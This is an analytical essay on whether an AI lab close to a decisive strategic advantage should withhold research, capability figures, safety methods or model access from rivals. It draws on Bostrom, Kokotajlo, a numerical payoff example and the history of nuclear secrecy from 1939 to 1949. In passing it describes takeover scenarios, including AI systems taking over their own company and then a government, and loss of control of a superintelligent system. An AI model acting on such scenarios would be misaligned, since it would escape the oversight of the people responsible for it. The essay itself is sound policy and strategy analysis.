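# Should an AI lab close to a decisive lead withhold its progress from rivals?

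## What a leading lab could withhold, and when the contest is zero-sum

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These companies, known in the field as labs, compete for customers, staff and computer chips as other technology firms do. But some of the people who run or study them expect AI to overtake human ability within years, and think that whoever gets there first could gain power that nobody else can check. If they are right, a lab's choice of what to publish and what to keep secret matters far more than an ordinary business decision. If a lab believes it is a few months from a lead that no rival could reverse, what should it share with its rivals in the meantime?

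Two common arguments that a leading lab should withhold nothing don't quite work as people usually state them. The first is that rivals catch up within months whatever the leader does. The second is that everyone has to live with the dangers of everyone else's systems. Both are meant to show that a lab gains less from secrecy than it thinks.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the supposed lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, who quotes the definition in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that this is a high bar. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. A lab or a country could come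 out of an AI race much more powerful than its rivals without having a decisive strategic advantage.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sketches two ways software could give its owner a decisive advantage. A superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) might cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattacks. Or it might improve itself repeatedly until its owner's scientific lead became insurmountable. This second route is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which can then help more. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) covers the economic version of the question and separates first-mover gains that fade from advantages that reinforce themselves.

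A near-decisive lead is one that its holder expects to become decisive if rivals don't catch up first, though the holder could be wrong. The rival most likely to prevent that is a fast follower, a developer that reaches the leader's level soon afterwards and more cheaply, by copying or by building on what the leader has shown to work. A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum contest, some outcomes are better than others for the two sides combined.

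### Withholding is not the same as slowing down

"Secrecy" can cover several kinds of information, and withholding each has quite different effects on a rival. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Four items matter most for a lab near the frontier (the most capable systems in existence, released or not).

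Research findings, including algorithms and code, help a rival most directly. Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, which makes the race closer. In a close race, the leader loses the option to pause. In Bostrom's example, a method for controlling an advanced system needs six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a long lead can take those six months, but one with rivals close behind would be overtaken by somebody less careful.

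Outsiders can learn from capability figures how far a lab has got, but not how to get there. Bostrom expected disclosing these figures to have mixed effects, because governments and the public can prepare, but rivals who learn how close the leader is may speed up. Governments can also see when to step in and take control, which gives a lab a selfish reason to withhold the figures.

Safety methods are techniques for finding a system's dangerous behaviour and keeping the system under control. Bostrom thought openness about these methods was "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't spill over into other kinds of openness. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the ways this condition can fail. Safety research can make systems more capable as a side effect, and a state that is ahead, or thinks it is, may refuse to cooperate because doing so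 would help its rival catch up.

Bostrom's list does not include access to the model itself, but now it should. Labs make money by selling access, and a customer can train another model on the outputs, a technique called distillation. The customer can then benefit from some of the lab's work without having to repeat it.

Timing complicates all four. Findings that a lab publishes years before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside, and a lab could start open and become secretive later. But Bostrom pointed out that if a lab can reverse its openness whenever it likes, that openness is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits.

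Withholding progress is different from pacing, which means deliberately developing capabilities below maximum speed so that safety work can keep up. A lab can do either without the other, but the two are easy to confuse when a lab delays a release. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, considers labs that keep building but hold new models back longer for testing. It rightly does not call this pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. Withholding can still make pacing easier, because a lab that has kept its findings to itself is more likely to have the six months in Bostrom's example. This is the best safety case for withholding findings, but it fails if the lab never uses that time.

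### A lab's lead and a country's lead

Much of the writing about decisive strategic advantage concerns countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how the idea spread in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that human-level AI was close and would arrive suddenly. It also argues that Chinese policymakers treat AI more like electricity, a technology to spread through the economy, than like a nuclear weapon. Labs have also adopted the national version of the argument. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on the computing power available to Chinese labs, so that democracies can get a commanding lead by 2028.

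A country's lead in AI can depend on things no single lab controls. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one, and argues that this matters more than a few months of research. If that is right, a US lab could tell its American competitors a good deal, and even lose its own lead to one of them, without reducing the country's lead, provided the information went no further.

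A company would also find it much harder than a country to turn a lead into domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group page on Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking everyone else's. Budgets have grown enormously since, so a company would now need a much smaller multiplier to reach the same share of output, but the point about force stands. Christiano did allow an exception for a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research abruptly became the thing that counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

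In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a company that takes over the US government rather than fighting it. The company does this through lobbying and activism that its technology has made far more effective, probably after its own AI systems have taken over the company. Christiano's arithmetic is a weak argument against this scenario, because a small group doesn't need to outproduce a large one to capture it.

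### The case for keeping quiet

Written out for a lab, the argument for withholding has five premises.

1. Some level of AI capability would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The lab will get there first if rivals learn nothing more from it.
3. What the lab hides stays hidden, and nobody rediscovers it, until the lead is permanent.
4. The lab prefers holding that advantage to seeing a rival hold it, or nobody.
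5. Nothing the lab could give away would bring it a benefit worth the lost ground.

It follows that the lab should withhold its progress. Public debate is mostly about the first two premises. Mateusz makes a similar complaint about the national version of the argument, saying that people debate whether to race without stating the underlying claims that such a technology is possible and that the US could build it soon enough. For a lab's decision, the third and fifth premises deserve more attention than they get.

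*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the third. In its model, several projects produce innovations, each decides whether to publish or hoard its own, and each can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the biggest hoard then has access to the most innovations, even though the rest of the world combined is producing more. A leader can therefore stay ahead by keeping its own innovations secret while everyone else's become public. Kokotajlo also conjectured that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has sometimes been enough to beat the entire world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

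Within a few months Kokotajlo noticed a mistake in this, and the correction, which came out in the 2021 review, is more useful than the original. The argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Roughly,

time lead = gap in ideas ÷ ideas the follower gains per year.

Suppose the leader has hoarded 100 ideas and the follower 10. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, the same gap of 90 ideas amounts to less than four months. The hoard sizes are Kokotajlo's, and the yearly rate is only for illustration. The review compares the projects to two cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. If each car is driven only by its own engine, a three-second head start remains three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both cars, the front car stays ahead in metres, but its head start in seconds shrinks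 greatly.

The main unknown is therefore how much of the progress happens inside the leading lab. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough. Recursive self-improvement could raise that share, since AI researchers that work only for their owner add nothing to the progress that all labs share. A commenter asked whether power over rivals depends on the gap in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, the original argument regains much of its force.

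### What followers change, and what they don't

Followers reply that the leader's advance will leak or rivals will rediscover it, ending the lead before the leader can make it permanent. Both sides will then have powerful systems, and each will have to live with the other's systems and accidents. Followers conclude that the contest will no longer be zero-sum, so the leader may as well cooperate.

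The first step has decent support. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, calls AI knowledge "leaky" and argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, since they copy the leader. ChinaTalk puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones. Even recursive self-improvement may not keep followers from catching up. In a short online post, Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having trained the earlier models. OpenAI could prevent this by using GPT-8 only in-house, which suggests that model access may be the most valuable thing to withhold late in the race.

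The second step is shakier, because the importance of a six-month lag depends on how long the leader needs to make its lead permanent. A follower six months behind is in time if that takes ten years, but too late if it takes six weeks. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, makes one good point in the follower's favor, that it needs only enough strength to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate. The political scientist James Fearon has similarly argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report both his view and the opposite worry, that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, but nobody has evidence that would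 decide between them.

Even if both steps hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a contest can be zero-sum even when followers catch up quickly. Suppose two firms divide a fixed number of customers, and one always matches the other's product within three months. Every customer that one firm wins, the other loses. Quick imitation changes which customers each firm has and for how long, but it doesn't change the total.

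A shared stake keeps the contest from being zero-sum, and only the third step supplies one. The clearest shared stake is a disaster that ruins both sides. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win the race, but everyone loses if humans lose control of a superintelligent system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) centers its model of two rival firms on a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This stake exists even if no rival ever catches up, because a leader running a system it can't control is in as much trouble as anyone.

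The argument from followers therefore mixes up two questions, whether secrecy works and whether the leader would gain anything by sharing. The existence of followers bears on the first because it casts doubt on the third premise. The answer to the second depends on the common danger. If secrecy doesn't work and the leader would gain nothing by sharing, secrecy is merely futile.

A shared stake doesn't guarantee cooperation either. The prisoner's dilemma is non-zero-sum, and both prisoners still betray each other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the standard case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) as such a dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. They reject this picture, arguing that racing raises the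 risks and provokes the opponent so much that it isn't in either side's own interest. This dispute is about the size of the payoffs, so it helps to assign them numbers.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show how the answer changes. Two developers divide a prize of 100, but a disaster leaves both with nothing. The leader can share its safety method or keep it to itself. Sharing makes a disaster less likely but also helps the follower's product, so the leader's portion of the prize shrinks.

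If the leader doesn't share, it gets 70 and the risk of disaster is 20%, so its position is worth 0.8 × 70 = 56. If it shares, it gets 65 and the risk is 10%, so its position is worth 0.9 × 65 = 58.5, which makes sharing the better choice. Near a decisive lead, the figures might be 95 at 2% risk without sharing (worth 93.1) and 85 at 1% risk with sharing (worth 84.15). In that case, withholding is better by a wide margin.

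The cases differ in both the division of the prize and the risk, so they don't by themselves show that cooperation breaks down as the decisive point approaches. Comparing each division of the prize at each level of risk shows which of the two makes cooperation break down.

| Leader's portion (withhold / share) | Disaster risk (withhold / share) | Value of withholding | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
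| 70 / 65 | 20% / 10% | 56 | **58.5** |
| 70 / 65 | 2% / 1% | **68.6** | 64.35 |
| 95 / 85 | 20% / 10% | 76 | **76.5** |
| 95 / 85 | 2% / 1% | **93.1** | 84.15 |

In every row, the decision depends on the risk of disaster. If sharing cuts that risk from 20% to 10%, the leader should share as long as it loses less than about 11% of its portion by doing so. If sharing cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, the leader should share only if it loses less than about 1%. For a leader close to a decisive strategic advantage that still faces a 20% risk of disaster, the result narrowly favors sharing its method.

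A longer lead doesn't clearly lower the risk. It gives the leader time to be careful, which is Bostrom's point about slack, but the systems that could deliver a decisive strategic advantage are also the most capable anyone has built, and their failure would be the worst. The leader's choice depends on how much sharing would reduce the risk. If nearly all the danger comes from the leader's own system, giving the follower a safety method might cut the risk only from 20% to 19%. The near-decisive leader then expects 76 from keeping the method and 68.85 from sharing it, so it keeps the method, even though the situation is still extremely dangerous for both.

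Other assumptions also reverse the answer. If the safety method gives the follower no commercial or strategic help, the leader's share of the prize doesn't shrink, and sharing is worthwhile at any level of risk, as long as it reduces that risk. So it matters a great deal whether safety methods also improve capabilities. The answer also depends on how heavily the lab weighs a disaster. The example gives disaster a value of zero, like a bankruptcy. A lab that cares about people outside the company would count it as a large loss. In the near-decisive case, sharing becomes worthwhile once that loss is about nine times the value of the whole prize, which is not an extreme weight to give human extinction. Fudenberg and Koh similarly note that in their model, firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took society's losses into account.

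A lab that cares only about its margin over the rival, however, will withhold in the first case. Withholding gives it 0.8 × (70 − 30) = 32, while sharing gives it 0.9 × (65 − 35) = 27, even though sharing would leave both developers with more. If both labs care only about their margins, the contest is zero-sum, even if disaster strikes, because the two margins always add up to zero. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in warning that officials who can't bear to lose may accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

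The near-decisive case is still not zero-sum, even though the leader does better by withholding. Sharing raises the two developers' combined expected value from 98 to 99. The follower gains 9.95 and the leader loses 8.95. If the follower could bind itself to leave the leader 94.1 of the prize instead of 85, both would come out ahead. Bostrom suggested arrangements of roughly this kind, such as rival developers holding stock in each other, so that each still gains when the other succeeds. But the combined gain is only about one point in a hundred, and the two labs would have to agree on the risk figures before they could find a deal that benefits both.

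## Nuclear secrecy and the American monopoly, 1939 to 1949

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest historical case to a near-decisive lead, and historians know it well enough to test the third premise of the argument for withholding, that what the leader hides stays hidden until the lead is permanent. Physicists began the secrecy six years before the first bomb, without government backing.

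### Szilard's campaign for silence

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. By early 1939 he was in New York, trying to stop colleagues from publishing measurements that would help Germany learn whether a uranium bomb was possible.

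Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the campaign from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard proposed that physicists submit papers to journals as usual, to secure credit for their discoveries, but that the journals delay printing them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. He later proposed extra pay for young physicists who kept their work secret, because they needed publications to make a name.

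The pact to withhold results nearly worked. Leading British physicists agreed, a group in Washington promised to hold back its results, and the editor of the main American physics journal was part of the plan. Niels Bohr, the senior Danish physicist, went along despite doubting it could succeed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. His team had already reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and an American press release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group got there first, so the secret seemed to be out. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University. Whoever broke it would get the credit, and with it funding for work on nuclear power. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each split releases three to four neutrons. According to Weart, that paper set off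 official programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Szilard had argued that Columbia should stay silent even if Paris did not, because Columbia would then know both sets of results while Joliot-Curie would know only his own and would eventually have to agree to silence too. The same reasoning appears in Kokotajlo's model of hoarded innovations, and it was correct for Columbia and Paris. But Szilard was worried about Germany, whose physicists could read whatever Joliot-Curie published.

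Secrecy returned piecemeal in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a prediction that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for chain reactions. The element, plutonium, turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process without seeing the connection. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee that vetted uranium papers for American journals, with no government involvement.

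The Berkeley paper did surprisingly little damage, because a published clue is of little help to a rival who doesn't recognize its significance. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the Soviets made use of the paper only three years later, after their spies had drawn their attention to plutonium.

### The graphite measurement

The withheld result that usually gets the most credit concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a cheaper candidate than heavy water, a rare form of water. In April 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when a senior colleague, George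 Pegram, made the same request.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg arrived at 7.5 millibarns for carbon's neutron absorption and concluded that carbon was unsuitable as a moderator. The German project settled on heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the same story in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, to argue that AI labs should guard their research far more closely.

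Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject most of this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had estimated carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns in 1939, so Fermi's figure would have confirmed a number the Germans already had. Bothe's measurement was also better than its reputation. His graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, really did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained boron. Bothe blamed the carbon because tests of the ash from burned graphite had shown little sign of boron.

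Fermi had run into the same puzzle two weeks earlier. The ash of his graphite absorbed less than half as many neutrons as its measured boron content implied. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping during the burning, but the physicist who had measured the boron, at a rival graphite company, told him that it probably wasn't. The Americans got around this problem with petroleum coke (the raw material for graphite) from a Pennsylvania oil company whose coke was exceptionally low in boron. With this coke and hotter furnaces, they had a working reactor by December 1942. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for steel.

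Publishing a measured value of 3.0 would probably have made Bothe suspect his sample sooner, but Wilhelm Hanle, another physicist in the project, found the boron within months anyway. When the German army reviewed the work in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. It handed the project to a civilian ministry because the project wouldn't decide the war. At most, the silence seems to have delayed a finding that Germany couldn't have acted on. A summary of Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is slightly more favourable, concluding that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference to a programme that was far behind for other reasons.

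### What Flerov read into the silence

The censorship also had a drawback, because readers could notice what was missing. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from them. According to Scientific Russia's profile of him, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union resume its own research. The names of prominent physicists had vanished from the journals too, according to Ord.

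Uranium had been the most exciting subject in physics in 1939, so when American papers on it became scarce, the most likely explanation was secrecy. A government at war was unlikely to impose secrecy unless its experts thought a bomb might work. American censorship therefore hid the methods but revealed that there was something to hide. Ord doubts that the United States had any realistic way to avoid this. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but evidently too few to conceal the censorship.

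Flerov's letter is easy to overrate, because Soviet intelligence had already received a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, part of its archive of Soviet documents, credits scientists and spies together with prodding Stalin into a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. In September 1944 the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading for more support.

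### How the monopoly ended

According to Ord, one of the most important secrets of the war was that a bomb was feasible. Governments were reluctant to spend a fortune on something that might take decades or never work. The United States revealed this secret when it destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a history of its project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described how the Americans had separated uranium isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb to compress a plutonium core with explosives. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons for publishing the report. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and expected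 the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was also concerned with what tens of thousands of former employees might reveal. An official account made clear which information they could discuss without risking prison.

Historians disagree about how much the Smyth Report gave away. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use to the Soviets, whose spies had already supplied much of it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on a history of the Soviet bomb by Michael Gordin, who thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong. Groves protected the most advanced details, but a follower can save much time just by knowing which general approaches worked. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because only a few people in Moscow could see the stolen papers, whereas thousands of Soviet engineers could use the report as a textbook.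 Soviet readers also compared its first two editions line by line and found that the second omitted a sentence about a by-product that can shut down a reactor. The omission showed them that the by-product mattered.

Spies gave the Soviets some 10,000 pages of material in all. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow the 1941 summary at about the time American scientists first saw the same research. In March 1943 a source, probably the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, reported that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 the Soviets received the implosion design from two spies. The second copy was valuable because the leaders of the Soviet project needed to know that the design wasn't an American trick, and they had reason to expect execution if the first test failed.

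These leaks also made it less effective to withhold uranium ore. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for making plutonium, and the Soviets now knew how to use plutonium.

American officials disagreed widely about how long their monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought it might take twenty. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a blog essay, compares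 the misjudgement to the way a technology can go from looking impossible to being inevitable. A simpler explanation for part of it is that Groves did not know how much the spies had taken, and a leader who doesn't know what has leaked will overestimate its lead.

The historian David Holloway estimated that without spies the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved one to two years. Gordin suspects that Soviet scientists spent so long checking the stolen data that it may have reduced their uncertainty without saving any time. By these estimates, perfect security would have extended the four-year American monopoly to six or seven years at most.

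### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1944 Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it, as a first step towards controlling it together. They refused. Soviet spies had been reporting on the work for three years, so the refusal hid little from Stalin and probably reduced trust somewhat.

After the war, the American government considered a far more radical step, putting nuclear technology under international control. A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer leading its advisers, produced a plan in March 1946. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, explains that the committee didn't trust ordinary inspections to catch cheats, so it proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards.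 A country that wanted a bomb would have to seize one of the authority's plants or open a secret mine, which would give other countries some time to react. Once the controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs. This was an offer to share a technology in return for restraint, and some AI developers have since made similar offers.

According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present it to the United Nations, added penalties that the Soviet Union could not veto. Within days, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a plan that reversed the order of its steps.

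| | Baruch Plan (American) | Gromyko Plan (Soviet) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every country accepts inspection and hands its uranium and dangerous plants to the authority | Every country bans the bomb, and the United States destroys its stockpile within three months |
| Later | The United States gives up its bombs | The powers work out inspection and enforcement |
| Who is exposed in between | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its mines and halted its project while America is still armed | The United States, which has disarmed without any way to check on Soviet work |

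Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. If the United States had backed out halfway through the Baruch Plan, it would have kept its bombs and learned where Soviet industry was. If the Soviet Union had stalled halfway through the Gromyko Plan, it could have kept building a bomb in secret against an opponent that had given up its only advantage over the Red Army. No order of steps could have removed the deeper inequality, because American physicists would still have known how to make a bomb after the last one was scrapped, and could have made another long before the Soviets made their first.

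*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviets rejected Baruch's plan because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. That is surely part of the explanation, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the Americans had given up whatever hope they had in the idea. The exposure of the Soviet atomic spy Alan Nunn May that year probably made agreement harder. The negotiators could not agree on the order of steps, but a better order could have worked only if both governments had wanted a deal.

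The superpowers did eventually reach an agreement, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue it became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. This is decent evidence that cooperation becomes easier when a rival catches up, though the treaty came after two decades of arms racing.

### Four years without dominance

The American monopoly was much weaker than it sounded. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, according to figures the government later declassified. Each bomb weighed some five tons and took a team of about 39 people two days to assemble. Only around 30 bombers could carry them, all in one unit in New Mexico. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that the attack would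 cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army could have overrun much of western Europe in the meantime.

To make the lead permanent, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet programme by force or a credible threat of force. Some people wanted this, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control. Truman's government never made such a threat. Nor did it bomb Soviet nuclear plants, the kind of sabotage some writers on AI expect between rival projects. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped for atomic weapons, and the Western powers relied on flying in food and coal.

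The monopoly restrained the Soviet Union for a while. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that Stalin refused to back a northern invasion of South Korea in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but supported one in 1950, partly because he believed that his own bomb would deter the Americans. The American lead still fell far short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Better secrecy wouldn't have closed that gap, because the United States was held back more by a shortage of bombs and of the will to use them than by a shortage of time.

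### What carries over to AI

Ord draws the most direct lesson for AI developers, concluding that safety work has to go on alongside the rest of development. Key ideas leaked from the American and British projects between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security and a remote laboratory. A developer that leaves safety work until just before a powerful system is finished is relying on a lead it will probably have lost by then. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's scenario, in which the leader has six months to spare for safety work.

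One objection is that the Soviet Union was unusually lucky in its spies. Communism appealed to many talented scientists in the 1940s, and nothing quite like that helps a rival today. Ord grants this but suggests that belief in open technology could have a similar effect. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, was a communist, but he also justified his spying by saying that the Soviet Union should not face blackmail from a country with the bomb. If a lab's staff came to believe that their employer was about to gain power over everyone else, some might well reason as he did. It might not take many, since spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce.

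Theft could matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. The Soviets had detailed implosion plans by October 1945 and still needed almost four years to produce the plutonium and build the weapon. Aschenbrenner stresses in *Situational Awareness* that a finished AI model is a large file of numbers. A thief needs enough chips to run it but doesn't have to repeat the work of making it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that stolen ideas are worth less if progress comes mainly from using more computing power, much as a bomb design is worth little without plutonium.

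Flerov's inference has a weaker parallel in AI. Aschenbrenner notes that leading labs have stopped publishing their advances. Rivals already know that these labs are building AI, because the labs sell it, so the most they could infer from the lack of publications is that the unreleased systems are further ahead than the ones on sale.

Zaidi and Dafoe list many other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Private companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and the public has seen no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Their most important point for a near-decisive lead is that further bombs add little once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. An AI system may also help to design its successor, which a bomb cannot do. America's failure to turn its monopoly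 into dominance is therefore only weak evidence that an AI leader would fail too.

The superpowers found it easier to bargain once neither could gain much by pulling further ahead. AI rivals may never reach that point through capability alone, which also makes the nuclear route to agreement harder to repeat. If they don't reach it, they would need another reason to stop, such as a shared fear of losing control of what they build.

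## Promises to help a rival: OpenAI's charter and sharing for restraint

In its 2018 charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It left the terms to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

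OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later found some support for this fear in a formal model, in which races are usually more dangerous if a small edge in performance has a big effect on who wins. If the lab in second place drops out and helps the leader, the leader has time for the six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example. OpenAI could drop out and help without abandoning its mission, because it had said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI.

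The promise binds OpenAI only when it is behind. While it leads, it could keep every finding secret without breaking the promise. In the same charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons, while sharing more of its safety work.

Helping the leader also makes its lead more likely to become permanent, because its nearest follower has quit and joined it. The clause therefore reduces the danger of a rushed accident but increases the danger that one project ends up with power nobody can check. OpenAI guards against this by requiring that the project be value-aligned and by making a general commitment to avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power. By 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was arguing instead that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring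 (Euronews, 2026). That view is hard to reconcile with helping whichever careful lab is closest to building AGI.

### Could OpenAI carry the promise out?

OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, since the charter contains no criteria and names no outside judge. A lab under competitive pressure can nearly always find fault with a competitor's values. The obvious candidate for help is Anthropic, which has close historical ties to OpenAI and also presents itself as careful, but relations between the two are bad. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that in late 2022 Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to speed up a competing product, and that ChatGPT came out two weeks later. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the labs have since failed at a much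 smaller form of cooperation, a deal to test each other's models, which collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

The condition also excludes the most worrying case, a reckless leader. OpenAI doesn't have to help such a leader and is free to keep racing against it.

The rival's odds of success are just as hard to judge. If the rival keeps its best systems secret, OpenAI may learn too late that the trigger has been met. The clause does give a leading lab some reason to reveal its progress, since it could gain a helper and lose a competitor. But if the leader doubts that OpenAI will honour the promise, disclosure would only show a competitor how fast it needs to go. Accepting help is also risky, because OpenAI's staff could hardly assist a project without learning how it works.

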